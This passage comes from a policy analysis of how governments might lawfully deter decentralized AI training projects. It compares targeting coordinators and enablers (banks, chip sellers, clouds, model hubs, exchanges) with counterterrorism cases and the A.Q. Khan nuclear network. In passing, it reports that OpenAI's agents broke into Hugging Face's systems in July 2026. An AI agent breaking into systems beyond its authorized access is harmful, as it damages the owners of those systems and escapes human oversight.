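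Jordan and Whitlark think killing nuclear scientists may delay a nuclear program but is unlikely to end it. Thousands of other people in Iran may have relevant knowledge, and the killings can turn scientists into martyrs and strengthen a government's wish for a bomb. William Tobey, in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, also considers the possible gains modest at best and warns that the attacks make diplomacy and inspections harder.

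The Institute for Science and International Security expects the 2025 losses to be harder to repair than earlier ones, because there were more of them and because Israel also tried to discourage replacements. Israel warned a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. This warning had the form of a deterrent threat, since it told people how to stay safe. It is unknown whether anyone left the field because of it.

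AI developers are civilians, and killing them would be unlawful and wrong, so none of this history is a model for dealing with them. It is relevant only because it shows how losing a few experts affects a project, and even nuclear weapons projects mostly lost time.

### Lawful measures against a coordinator

A coordinator can leave a project for many reasons besides arrest. Price's data include 95 cases in which a leader resigned, died naturally, was expelled by his own group or made peace with the government, and these changes also made groups more likely to end. This result somewhat overstates the effect of peaceful departures, since a leader who signs a ceasefire and enters politics has more or less ended the group already. But it suggests that a leader's absence hurts an organization, however it comes about.

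An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a person who disobeys can be fined or jailed for contempt. It suits a training run because a court can issue it while the run is under way. In American federal courts it also binds people who know about the order and act together with the person it names, so a volunteer who knowingly took over on the coordinator's behalf could be in contempt too. But a court needs a law that the project is breaking and authority over the people involved, and it may lack either when the organizers live in several countries.

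A prosecution is slower and usually comes after the training run has finished, so its main use would be as a warning. The field is small enough that news of a case would spread quickly, which is some reason to expect a stronger deterrent effect than Tominaga found among militant groups.

Governments could also offer coordinators other work. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Few people have led a large decentralized training run, so hiring them would cost little by the standards of the AI industry. Job offers would not tempt those who object to big companies controlling AI, and they might reward people who start risky projects in the hope of being bought out. Deterrence requires that coordinators have a better alternative to continuing, and a job offer combined with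 the threat of an injunction would give them one.

All three measures leave the coordinator able to negotiate. Someone who controls the project's accounts and has the contributors' trust can pause a training run, agree to safety tests or tell everyone to stop. As with Öcalan, this works only if the government does what it agreed to do.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

In April 2026 a decentralized project lost its coordinator without government involvement. Covenant AI, which had trained Covenant-72B, left Bittensor, the network through which it paid its contributors. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019, and Fortune (2025) put the total value of its token, TAO, at $2.7 billion in December 2025. The network consists of subnets, each with an owner and one specialized task, and Covenant AI ran three of them.

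Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced its departure from the network on April 9. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that three people officially managed upgrades to the network but Steeves controlled it. He accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own community channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and conspicuously selling tokens during disputes to pressure it. According to AMBCrypto, the company said it could not ask people to invest in a foundation "that one person can undermine at will".

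Steeves disputed every charge, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. He said he had no power to suspend payments on his own and that Dare had closed the channels himself. He admitted selling some tokens, but said they were less than 1 percent of his investment and that he sold them because the subnets were not running. A well-known member of the community accused Dare of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO as he left. Nobody had independently confirmed this, and Dare had not responded.

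TAO fell from about $338 to $253 within a day and then partly recovered. The token of Templar, one of Covenant AI's subnets, lost 63 percent. These falls reflected investors' fears, but the network kept working. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* describes another subnet, Affine, where contributors earn tokens by further training the best current model.

It was less clear whether a larger successor to Covenant-72B would follow. Dare said the team would continue its work outside Bittensor and announce new projects soon, but The Block's report gives no size or date for another training run. The team would need to recruit new contributors or find another way to pay the existing ones.

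Dare's and Steeves's accounts conflict on almost everything except the importance of a few people. Dare's implies that one man could cripple a project by cutting off its payments, while Steeves's implies that the subnets had already stopped. In neither version did the contributors carry on without the team. The case is an imperfect test of removing leaders, because the contributors lost their coordinator and their source of income at the same time, and because the team left by choice and was free to start again, whereas an injunction would still bind it on its next network.

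Steeves responded by promising subnets that could run "headless". He proposed that owners lock up their tokens as a sign of commitment. Investors would then see well in advance if an owner planned to leave, and could move their support to "another team, or agent". Like al-Qaeda in Iraq's rules of succession, these changes are meant to make the person at the top replaceable.

### Whether open code makes a coordinator replaceable

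A successor to Covenant AI could start with the published model and the public design of its scoring software. By Jordan's standards, the organization looks resilient. Its code does some of what a bureaucracy does by keeping the rules in force when people leave. Its surplus of applicants is a kind of popular support, and the belief that nobody should own AI does not depend on Sam Dare.

Price's question, whether the successor would be any good, is harder to answer. The successor would have to make the decisions that software cannot, and convince people who rent out expensive chips that they will be paid. Nobody can get those skills or that trust by downloading the project's files. Projects of this kind are also only a few years old, the age at which Price and Jordan both found groups most fragile.

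Johnston argues that insurgents scattered into isolated cells by decapitation find it difficult to organize large, sustained operations, although some analysts fear that scattering makes them harder to beat. Jordan has found that groups which were already decentralized survive the loss of a leader better. But while a few militants can carry out an attack on their own, training a large model takes more than a few contributors, and they must all work on the same version of the model, round after round, for weeks or months. Removing a coordinator in the middle of a run is therefore more disruptive than it would be for a militant group of the same size.

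Losing a coordinator would probably disrupt a project only temporarily, and the length of the disruption would depend on how many people could do the job. That number could stop mattering if an AI agent managed the project, a possibility raised by Steeves's word "agent". The project could then replace its coordinator by starting another copy of the software. There would be no human coordinator to enjoin or hire away, but the agent would still need a server and someone to pay for it.

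## Threatening the suppliers, hosts and financiers

A project that can replace its coordinator still has to get chips, storage and money from firms that have addresses, owners and licenses they could lose. Indirect deterrence means threatening an enabler so that it restrains or abandons an actor the government cannot reach. Sin traces the idea to a 1998 article by Robert Harkavy. In Sin's example, the United States could warn Iran that it would hold Iran responsible for any Hezbollah attack on American interests, leaving Iran to restrain the group.

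Threatening a supplier, host or financier deters only that enabler. The group or project it served loses a service but may be as determined as before, so the effect on that group or project is closer to denial or incapacitation.

Threatening suppliers, hosts and financiers works only if the government can find them and they care more about their business than about their customers' cause. They must also be able to tell bad customers from good ones, and be hard for the bad ones to replace. In a review, START (2012), a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, found mostly anecdotal evidence that such threats work on terrorists' supporters. Its examples include Iran cutting its support for terrorism in the 1990s for fear of American pressure, and British clerics toning down their sermons after a 2006 law against glorifying terrorism.

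### Banks and terrorist money

Banks easily meet the first two conditions. They are easy to find, few have any interest in a militant cause, and governments have punished them heavily. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over weak controls on criminal money, and BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking sanctions.

Banks are bad at recognizing terrorists. The September 11 hijackers held American bank accounts in their own names and received ordinary wire transfers. According to the staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, no bank reported any of their transactions as suspicious before the attacks. The plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, spread over years and many small payments. The British government put the cost of the 2005 London bombings at less than £8,000, a sum no bank could be expected to notice.

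Financial controls worked better against al-Qaida as an organization. It had been spending about $30 million a year, most of which came from Gulf donors it could not easily replace. Saudi Arabia began to police donors and charities seriously after bombings in Riyadh in May 2003. In 2005 al-Qaida's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the head of its Iraqi branch asking for about $100,000 and explaining that many of al-Qaida's sources of money had been cut off. The Islamic State later avoided this problem for some years by taxing the people it ruled and selling their oil.

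The controls therefore seem to have hurt an organization with a payroll but done little against a small cell. They were also expensive. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that rules against all kinds of money laundering deprive criminals of less than 0.1 percent of their proceeds, and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what governments recover. His estimate doesn't count the laundering that the rules deter, but they would have to deter a lot of it to justify their cost.

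Some of the harm fell on lawful customers. In February 2015 the Californian bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of the transfer companies. Somalis abroad were then sending home about $1.3 billion a year. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks.

### Why firms drop whole groups of customers

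Closing those accounts was a reasonable business decision. Suppose a firm cannot tell which customers in some group are dangerous. It loses money on the group if

*s* × *d* × *F* > *m*

where *s* is the share of dangerous customers, *d* is the chance that the government catches the firm serving one, *F* is the fine, and *m* is the profit on an average customer. If one customer in 5,000 is dangerous, the chance of being caught is 10 percent and the fine is $200 million, each customer carries an expected fine of $4,000. A firm that earns $2,000 per customer will drop all 5,000 to be rid of one.

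If a $500 check catches 80 percent of dangerous customers, though, the expected fine falls to $800, and the firm can keep the group and still make $700 on each customer. If the check catches only 30 percent, the expected fine is $2,800, and the firm drops everyone. Larger fines make firms more likely to drop everyone unless the checks improve too, so a government that wants enablers to be careful has to help them recognize the customers it is worried about.

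### Chip sellers and resellers

American export controls are the strongest rules on chip sellers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licenses and fines violators, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that a license requirement for advanced chips depends on the buyer's nationality as well as its location, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad need a license too. Since November 19, exporters have also needed a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Bills in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale.

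A seller can cut off a suspect customer quickly once the government asks about it, but may supply that customer for a long time before then. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury secretary complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company.

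Chipmakers meet three of the conditions because they are few, commercial and almost impossible to replace. But they cannot tell customers apart once chips pass through resellers. Megaspeed was a large buyer with a suspicious pattern of trade, but a participant in a training run like Covenant-72B needs only one server with eight chips, which looks like any other small company's order. If the buyer is breaking no law, the seller has no violation to detect.

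### Clouds and rented compute

A customer who rents chips in another country never imports them, and so avoids controls on shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. According to the National Law Review, the companies would have to record customers' names, addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses they log in from, along with anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer. Ansari thinks such checks are straightforward for one provider, but a customer it turns away can divide the work among several.

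The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, applies to data centers worldwide. Those that use American chips to supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo now need a license, and must investigate who owns their customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 333 of these chips.

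Early signs suggest that the rule will hurt large developers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, expects the time between its major models to double from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule on a model of about 3 trillion parameters, though part of the delay comes from American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. As the theory predicts, some data centers in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones.

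The rule would not have applied to Covenant-72B. It was trained on about 160 chips, less than half the threshold, and they belonged to separate participants who were not necessarily Chinese. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and raise a warning as the total approaches a regulatory limit. This would not help much either. A B200 running at full speed would need about 1.2 million hours to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A participant who runs eight of them for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, less than half a percent of that. Only a provider that knew which customers were working on the same model could add up their chip-hours.

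### Model hubs and the debate over banning open-weight models

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which national regulators and the European Commission enforce, a model hub such as Hugging Face must process notices of illegal content. This does not help against a dangerous model that no law forbids. Export controls help little more, because American ones generally exempt published technology. China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

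The United States came closest to putting pressure on hosts in 2026. On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that nearly matched the best American models and cost much less to use. Officials began to discuss restricting Chinese open-weight models, citing cybersecurity and America's lead in AI. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they had considered three measures the year before: putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist; publishing a security warning about them; and requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation had stopped all three.

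The liability proposal was a clear example of indirect deterrence. Nobody can guarantee that a large model is free of hidden flaws, so the proposal would probably have led careful companies to drop Chinese models altogether, and could have had the same effect as a ban.

In July 2026 the options again included sanctions and the blacklist, along with a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, had pushed for restrictions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he did not support a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against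 restrictions. Nearly 200 start-ups told the administration in writing that smaller developers depended on Chinese models, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*.

The opponents raised practical as well as commercial objections. Atlantic Council analysts asked what a ban would mean for an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or for a version improved by an American start-up and hosted in Europe. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

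By late July the administration was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had blacklisted none of the Chinese developers. One of Axios's sources expected slower pressure to continue through procurement rules, blacklist threats and public campaigns against American companies that use the Chinese models.

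This dispute was about Chinese companies, which have offices and investors. If an anonymous group released a model, the hub hosting it would be the only firm left to threaten. The hub would comply, since it has nothing to gain from defending one model among millions, but copies would already be circulating. Pressure on hubs is therefore more useful before publication. If a hub announced that it would not host models above some level of danger without safety tests, contributors who want recognition would have a reason to insist on the tests.

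### Card processors and token services

Payment companies can act against legal activity by ending a contract. Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images, many of them pornographic. Its card processor objected to explicit AI-generated images and stopped serving it in May 2025. The same month, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, many of which users had created to make fake pornography. Its reasons included pressure from payment companies and new laws on such images.

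Civitai kept operating by accepting other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. So the site was easier to influence than the people uploading the models. The processor acted without a court or regulator deciding what was harmful, and much of the material it objected to was legal.

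For cryptocurrency, the most developed rules concern stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar. *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/Sanctions Rules for Stablecoin Issuers Under GENIUS Act* (Hardy, Balthazor and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by two Treasury offices to make American issuers run programs against money laundering and sanctions evasion, much as banks do. Because issuers can usually freeze tokens, they are especially useful enablers to threaten.

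Bittensor's token, TAO, has no such issuer, so a government would have to press the exchanges where contributors turn TAO into ordinary money. Exchanges in the United States must already identify their customers. (Sanctions on software that nobody controls, such as the payment mixer Tornado Cash, raise legal problems of their own.) An exchange would drop a token quickly if the Treasury named it. Dropping TAO would hurt every project on the network, including the harmless ones, but it would not affect unpaid volunteers.

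### What American courts require

An enabler may also fear lawsuits by victims, but two unanimous Supreme Court judgments have made that threat weak for firms that serve the general public.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that holds liable anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that the Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, and the family argued that they had done too little to remove the group.

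The Court applied a test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman was liable for a murder that her partner committed during a burglary. She had kept the books for his stolen goods for years and must have known roughly what he did. Under the test, the defendant must be generally aware of its part in an illegal activity and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong itself. Greater knowledge can make up for less help, and vice versa. The Court found that the companies had offered the Islamic State the same service as everyone else and had no special connection to the attack, and that failing to remove bad users did not make them participants. The Court left room for liability where a firm's help is so systematic that it effectively joins in every act the group commits.

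In the copyright case *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices of piracy by its customers. Cox cut off 32 customers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability on which the award rested. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way, which it shows by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough.

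The judgments interpret particular bodies of law, but they have similar implications for AI. A storage company would probably not be liable for harm a dangerous model caused merely because it kept a group's account open after learning that the group was training the model on its servers. A service built for that group, or one that advertised that it accepted models other hosts refused, would be more likely to be liable. A coordinator could also be liable, since it plans the work.

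These limits apply to claims that a firm assisted somebody else's wrong. Congress can still impose duties on the firm itself, as export controls and sanctions do. A company can owe civil penalties under either for serving a prohibited customer, even if it meant no harm. A government that wants to deter enablers of AI projects cannot rely on victims to sue them, so it needs a statute or regulation that specifies what they must check.

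### Lawful users, research and moving abroad

Strict duties again create a risk that firms will drop lawful customers, who make up a very high share of customers in AI. Universities and small companies rent chips in the same quantities as a participant in a decentralized training run, so a cloud company that feared heavy fines might turn them away or demand paperwork they cannot afford.

Broad pressure on model hubs would also harm research and defense. The Atlantic Council points out that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for its forensic analysis after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models. A rule that frightened hosts into dropping these models would affect many ordinary products.

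Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model be required to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the market. Hosts could then look up a model's results instead of guessing at its risks. The proposal would need a testing body able to keep up with new models, and it does not address models whose makers never submit them.

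The objection that customers will move abroad is stronger for some enablers than for others. Weights can move to another host in hours and a token project can move to a foreign exchange in days, but few countries have large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has tried to keep customers from using the chips in those countries by threatening the countries' governments. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, or make it harder for them to buy chips. Malaysia is already preparing to put its data centers on alert about blacklisted companies. Such threats are credible against a country that wants to host billions of dollars' worth of data centers. They would be disproportionate and hard to believe if the offender were a hobbyist with eight rented chips, and a government that made them anyway would have to explain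 why its own small cloud companies had similar customers.

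## The A.Q. Khan network and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Governments can stop dangerous goods in transit and break up the business that sells them, instead of threatening suppliers. The best-known example is the breakup of the A.Q. Khan network, which sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network had no headquarters to bomb, but it ended within a few months in 2003 and 2004.

### A supplier to three governments

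Enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel for reactors or, taken further, for bombs. It usually requires thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Khan obtained Dutch and German centrifuge designs after working in the Netherlands and took them to Pakistan in 1976. The state laboratory he built there enriched the uranium for Pakistan's first nuclear test in 1998.

Pakistan could not make all the parts itself, so Khan bought many of them from European businessmen. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan relied on these suppliers for about 25 years. Khan then used the same contacts to sell to other countries.

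Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, described how the network divided the work. Khan was its director, chief scientist and main salesman. His deputy, the Sri Lankan businessman B.S.A. Tahir, used a computer company in Dubai to handle the money and shipping. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and agents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa set up front companies to buy what the factory could not make. Engineers in South Africa built equipment for Libya's enrichment plant. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco supplied parts and expertise.

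Tahir told the Malaysian police that in the mid-1990s Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges. By 2002 British intelligence had concluded that Khan ran the first private enterprise to offer a country everything it needed to make highly enriched uranium for weapons.

The suppliers mostly wanted money. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), summarizing journalist Steve Coll's interviews with some of them, describes well-to-do businessmen who exploited gaps in export law. They were unlike the militants whom Bush had called undeterrable in 2002. In the 2004 speech he threatened the suppliers directly: "We will find you, and we're not going to rest until you are stopped."

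### From infiltration to confession

American intelligence had followed Khan's purchases for more than two decades, but Washington usually put its relations with Pakistan first. British analysts saw by early 2000 that Khan was running an international sales network, and they held off acting for about three years to trace the rest of it. The CIA's part was small. James Lawler, a former CIA officer, has said that no more than ten people at headquarters worked on it full time, according to NDTV.

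Some of the best information came from inside the network. David Albright and Michael Rietz, who attended the Tinners' trial for the Institute for Science and International Security, report in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that the family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. Press reports say Urs Tinner had begun helping the agency two or three years earlier.

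In October 2003 the agencies tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory to Dubai, where workers loaded it onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and German governments. Inspectors there found containers of centrifuge parts that the ship's papers listed as used machinery.

Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The seizure probably contributed to the decision, but Libya was already discussing it with Britain and the United States when the ship was stopped. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been seeking better relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely for economic reasons.

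Libya's disclosures made it impossible for Pakistan to keep protecting Khan. A few months earlier, the CIA's director had confronted President Pervez Musharraf in New York with evidence against Khan. According to the Carnegie Council (2006), a phone call from the American secretary of state in late January 2004 ended Khan's career. Khan confessed on national television on February 4, and Musharraf pardoned him.

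### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

The BBC China's cargo was seized less than five months after Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which governments help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the materials for making them. He was responding partly to an embarrassing incident in December 2002, when a Spanish warship stopped the So San, a vessel carrying 15 North Korean missiles to Yemen. The boarding was legal, but nobody had a legal basis for seizing the missiles, so the Spanish and American authorities let the ship go.

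The PSI created no new law to close that gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes the initiative as a voluntary arrangement with no secretariat or budget of its own. Members promise to use their existing legal powers, strengthen them where they are weak, and consider requests to board their ships.

Those powers depend on where the cargo is. In port, a government can search a ship and seize goods that violate its own laws. Officials compare this to police stopping a suspicious car for a broken tail light. On the high seas, a navy generally needs the consent of the country whose flag a ship flies before boarding it. More than 70 percent of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, often to avoid taxes and regulation, so the United States signed boarding agreements with 11 countries that register foreign-owned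 ships, including Panama and Liberia. These agreements typically give the flag country two hours to refuse a boarding request. Government ships and aircraft are exempt, so the PSI could not have stopped the Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in 2002.

By December 2025, 116 countries had endorsed the initiative, up from 11 at the start. Members also hold joint exercises, including one in Tokyo that month in which experts from 26 countries took part, with ships at sea and searches in port. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says such exercises show smugglers that governments are watching them. That would be deterrence by denial, but nobody has measured the effect.

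### Who deserves credit for the BBC China

American officials repeatedly presented the seizure as the PSI's first great success. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had proved its worth by stopping the shipment. John Bolton, the official most closely associated with the PSI, thought the seizure might have been what persuaded Libya to give up its weapons programs.

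John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, contradicted them in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005), saying that the operation was separate from the PSI and grew out of the earlier effort to uncover Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation agreed, but added that it was "in the spirit of PSI". Within days, Rice was describing the initiative only as a framework for the seizure, and her spokesman acknowledged that other efforts had contributed. Another official called the question irrelevant because the PSI exists to make such cooperation easier. Two former officials still implied the original claim in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*.

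Wolf's account fits the evidence better. The operation depended on years of spying, a cooperative shipowner and two governments that already had the power to act. Germany had also stopped such shipments before the PSI existed. The initiative may have made it easier for the governments to contact each other.

The PSI's later record is hard to judge. An American official said that members had worked together about two dozen times between April 2005 and April 2006 to stop transfers to weapons programs. The Congressional Research Service notes that they might have done so without the PSI, and that a rise in interceptions can reflect more smuggling.

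### What happened to the members

Albright and Rietz put the number of key people in the network at 50 or more, of whom courts convicted only a handful. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* gives the Swiss defendants' sentences, and Expatica (2008) covers the South African plea agreements.

| Member | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Director | Confessed, received a pardon, spent several years under house arrest |
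| B.S.A. Tahir | Finance and shipping | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Urs Tinner | Parts and expertise | 50 months, all served before the trial |
| Marco Tinner | Parts and family accounts | 41 months, all served before the trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Parts, contact with Khan since the 1970s | Two years suspended, after five months in custody |
| Gotthard Lerch | Equipment for Libya's plant | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
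| Gerhard Wisser | Built equipment in South Africa | 18 years, suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | Worked for Wisser | 13 years, suspended |

About half a dozen of Khan's lieutenants, and many of the subcontractors, never faced trial.

These cases were difficult partly because the network crossed so many borders. Deutsche Welle's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports that Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 after the court found that the German government had withheld documents. Two potential witnesses against him were abroad, Tahir in Malaysia and Wisser in South Africa.

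The Tinners' work for the CIA hindered the Swiss prosecution. American officials pressed Switzerland to treat the family leniently, and the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence. The judges thought the agreed sentences too short but accepted them because a full trial might have ended in acquittal.

### Would this deter a successor?

Albright and Rietz argue that the Tinner case sends a strong message of deterrence, but their own figures make this doubtful. The three Tinners, Lerch and Tahir were locked up for a total of about 14 years. Averaged over 50 key people, that is a little more than three months each. The Tinner family received 25.6 million Swiss francs, nearly all of it from Tahir. Some of that money must have paid for making the goods, and the average leaves out house arrest, legal costs and disgrace. Even so, a skilled engineer motivated by money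 might accept the risk.

One supplier, Henk Slebos, carried on after a conviction. He was easy to find, but his chance of serious punishment was low. Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had known Khan since they were students, told a court in 1985 that he had supplied Khan regularly since 1977. *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, reports that an appeals court reduced his one-year sentence to six months, suspended, and a fine. The group says the authorities had known of his dealings since the late 1970s. Dawn reports that a court convicted him again in 2005 for exports to Pakistan between 1999 and 2002, and gave him 12 months, eight of them suspended.

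There is better evidence that fear of discovery works. The Swiss judges concluded that the Tinners had helped the CIA mainly because they were afraid of what would happen if they refused and because Tahir was behind on his payments. A successor would wonder which of his own partners might do the same. That prospect is more worrying than the prison sentences, and it costs a government much less than a trial.

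Governments kept buying after Khan fell. The interceptions in 2005 and 2006 included equipment for Iran's missile and nuclear programs. In 2014 American prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, of using front companies to sell materials for Iran's missiles. *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023) reports that a senior American official said at the anniversary that long-standing trends in proliferation had worsened. But these networks mostly buy particular parts for one government. No private seller has publicly emerged since Khan to offer designs, centrifuges and technical help to whichever government could pay.

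### Why nobody rebuilt it

One explanation is that the network depended on a few people and could not survive their exposure. Khan had the designs and the reputation, and Tahir knew the customers, the accounts and the shipping routes. Removing leaders tends to work when they are very hard to replace, as both men would have been. The members who stayed free could presumably still make parts, but they did not start again on the same scale.

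This seems right but incomplete. Intelligence agencies had known about Khan for years, and that did not stop the network. Pakistan removed him as head of the state laboratory in 2001, but the network kept trading for more than two years. It ended only after Pakistan investigated him and put him under house arrest. Libya, a major customer, gave up its program at almost the same time. A successor would have had to replace that customer as well as the people, so we cannot tell from this case how much losing Khan and Tahir alone would have mattered.

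### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious similarity is that centrifuge parts and advanced chips are both physical goods that few companies can make well, and governments can stop either in transit if they know about the shipment. However, Libya had to bring its centrifuge parts together in one country to build a plant. The participants in the Covenant-72B training run used about 20 servers at a time, few enough to fit in a single shipping container, and did not have to ship them anywhere.

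A crate of centrifuge parts bound for a secret weapons program is evidence of a crime, but a crate of AI servers is legal cargo unless export controls forbid selling to the buyer. The PSI covers weapons of mass destruction and related materials, so its members would need a new agreement to use it against chip smuggling.

Neither the PSI nor any navy can do much about digital files, which are a problem in both cases. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that much of the network's sensitive information, including on weapon design, "existed in electronic form", according to The Independent. Investigators found blueprints for at least two types of nuclear weapon on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates, the Tinners, and Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the family still had copies.

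The Swiss government's attempt to destroy its evidence on the Khan network shows how hard it is to recall files even when nobody is trying to spread them. It erased about 500 gigabytes from more than 80 drives, but copies survived in its own archives and with foreign governments, and prosecutors used them to rebuild their case. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in a little over three hours.

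Stolen weapon designs are also less useful on their own than stolen or published weights. A government with Khan's blueprints still needed uranium, centrifuges and engineers, and others could try to stop it from getting them. A model's weights are the finished product, so whoever has them needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it. PSI members have listed "intangible technology transfers" among their problems since at least 2017, but their exercises still consist largely of searching ships.

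Khan's relationship with the state has no close equivalent in a volunteer AI project. He was on Pakistan's payroll and sold designs that belonged to its government. Albright and Rietz believe he acted without its authority in Iran and Libya and went beyond what it had approved in North Korea. He later claimed he had only followed orders. Either way, his position protected him from prosecution and gave the United States one president to pressure. A decentralized project has no such protector, so the police can treat its members like anyone else. But if the members live in ten countries, prosecuting them all requires ten governments to agree that they have done something wrong.

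The Khan network most resembles decentralized AI development in its reliance on a few people, since few engineers can coordinate a large decentralized training run. Khan's business depended on false cargo lists and front companies that nobody investigated, but exposure would not hurt most of today's AI projects because they are already public. Infiltration would therefore be most useful against a hidden AI project, where one frightened or unpaid member could reveal as much as the Tinners did.

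An agency that infiltrated a hidden AI project would have less time to act than the agencies that pursued Khan. Those agencies let him trade for about three years while they traced his suppliers, and could still seize the BBC China's cargo and dismantle Libya's program afterward. If an agency waited that long to identify everyone in an AI project, the members might publish the model first, and seizing their copies would no longer contain it.

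## Tornado Cash: sanctioning and prosecuting decentralized software

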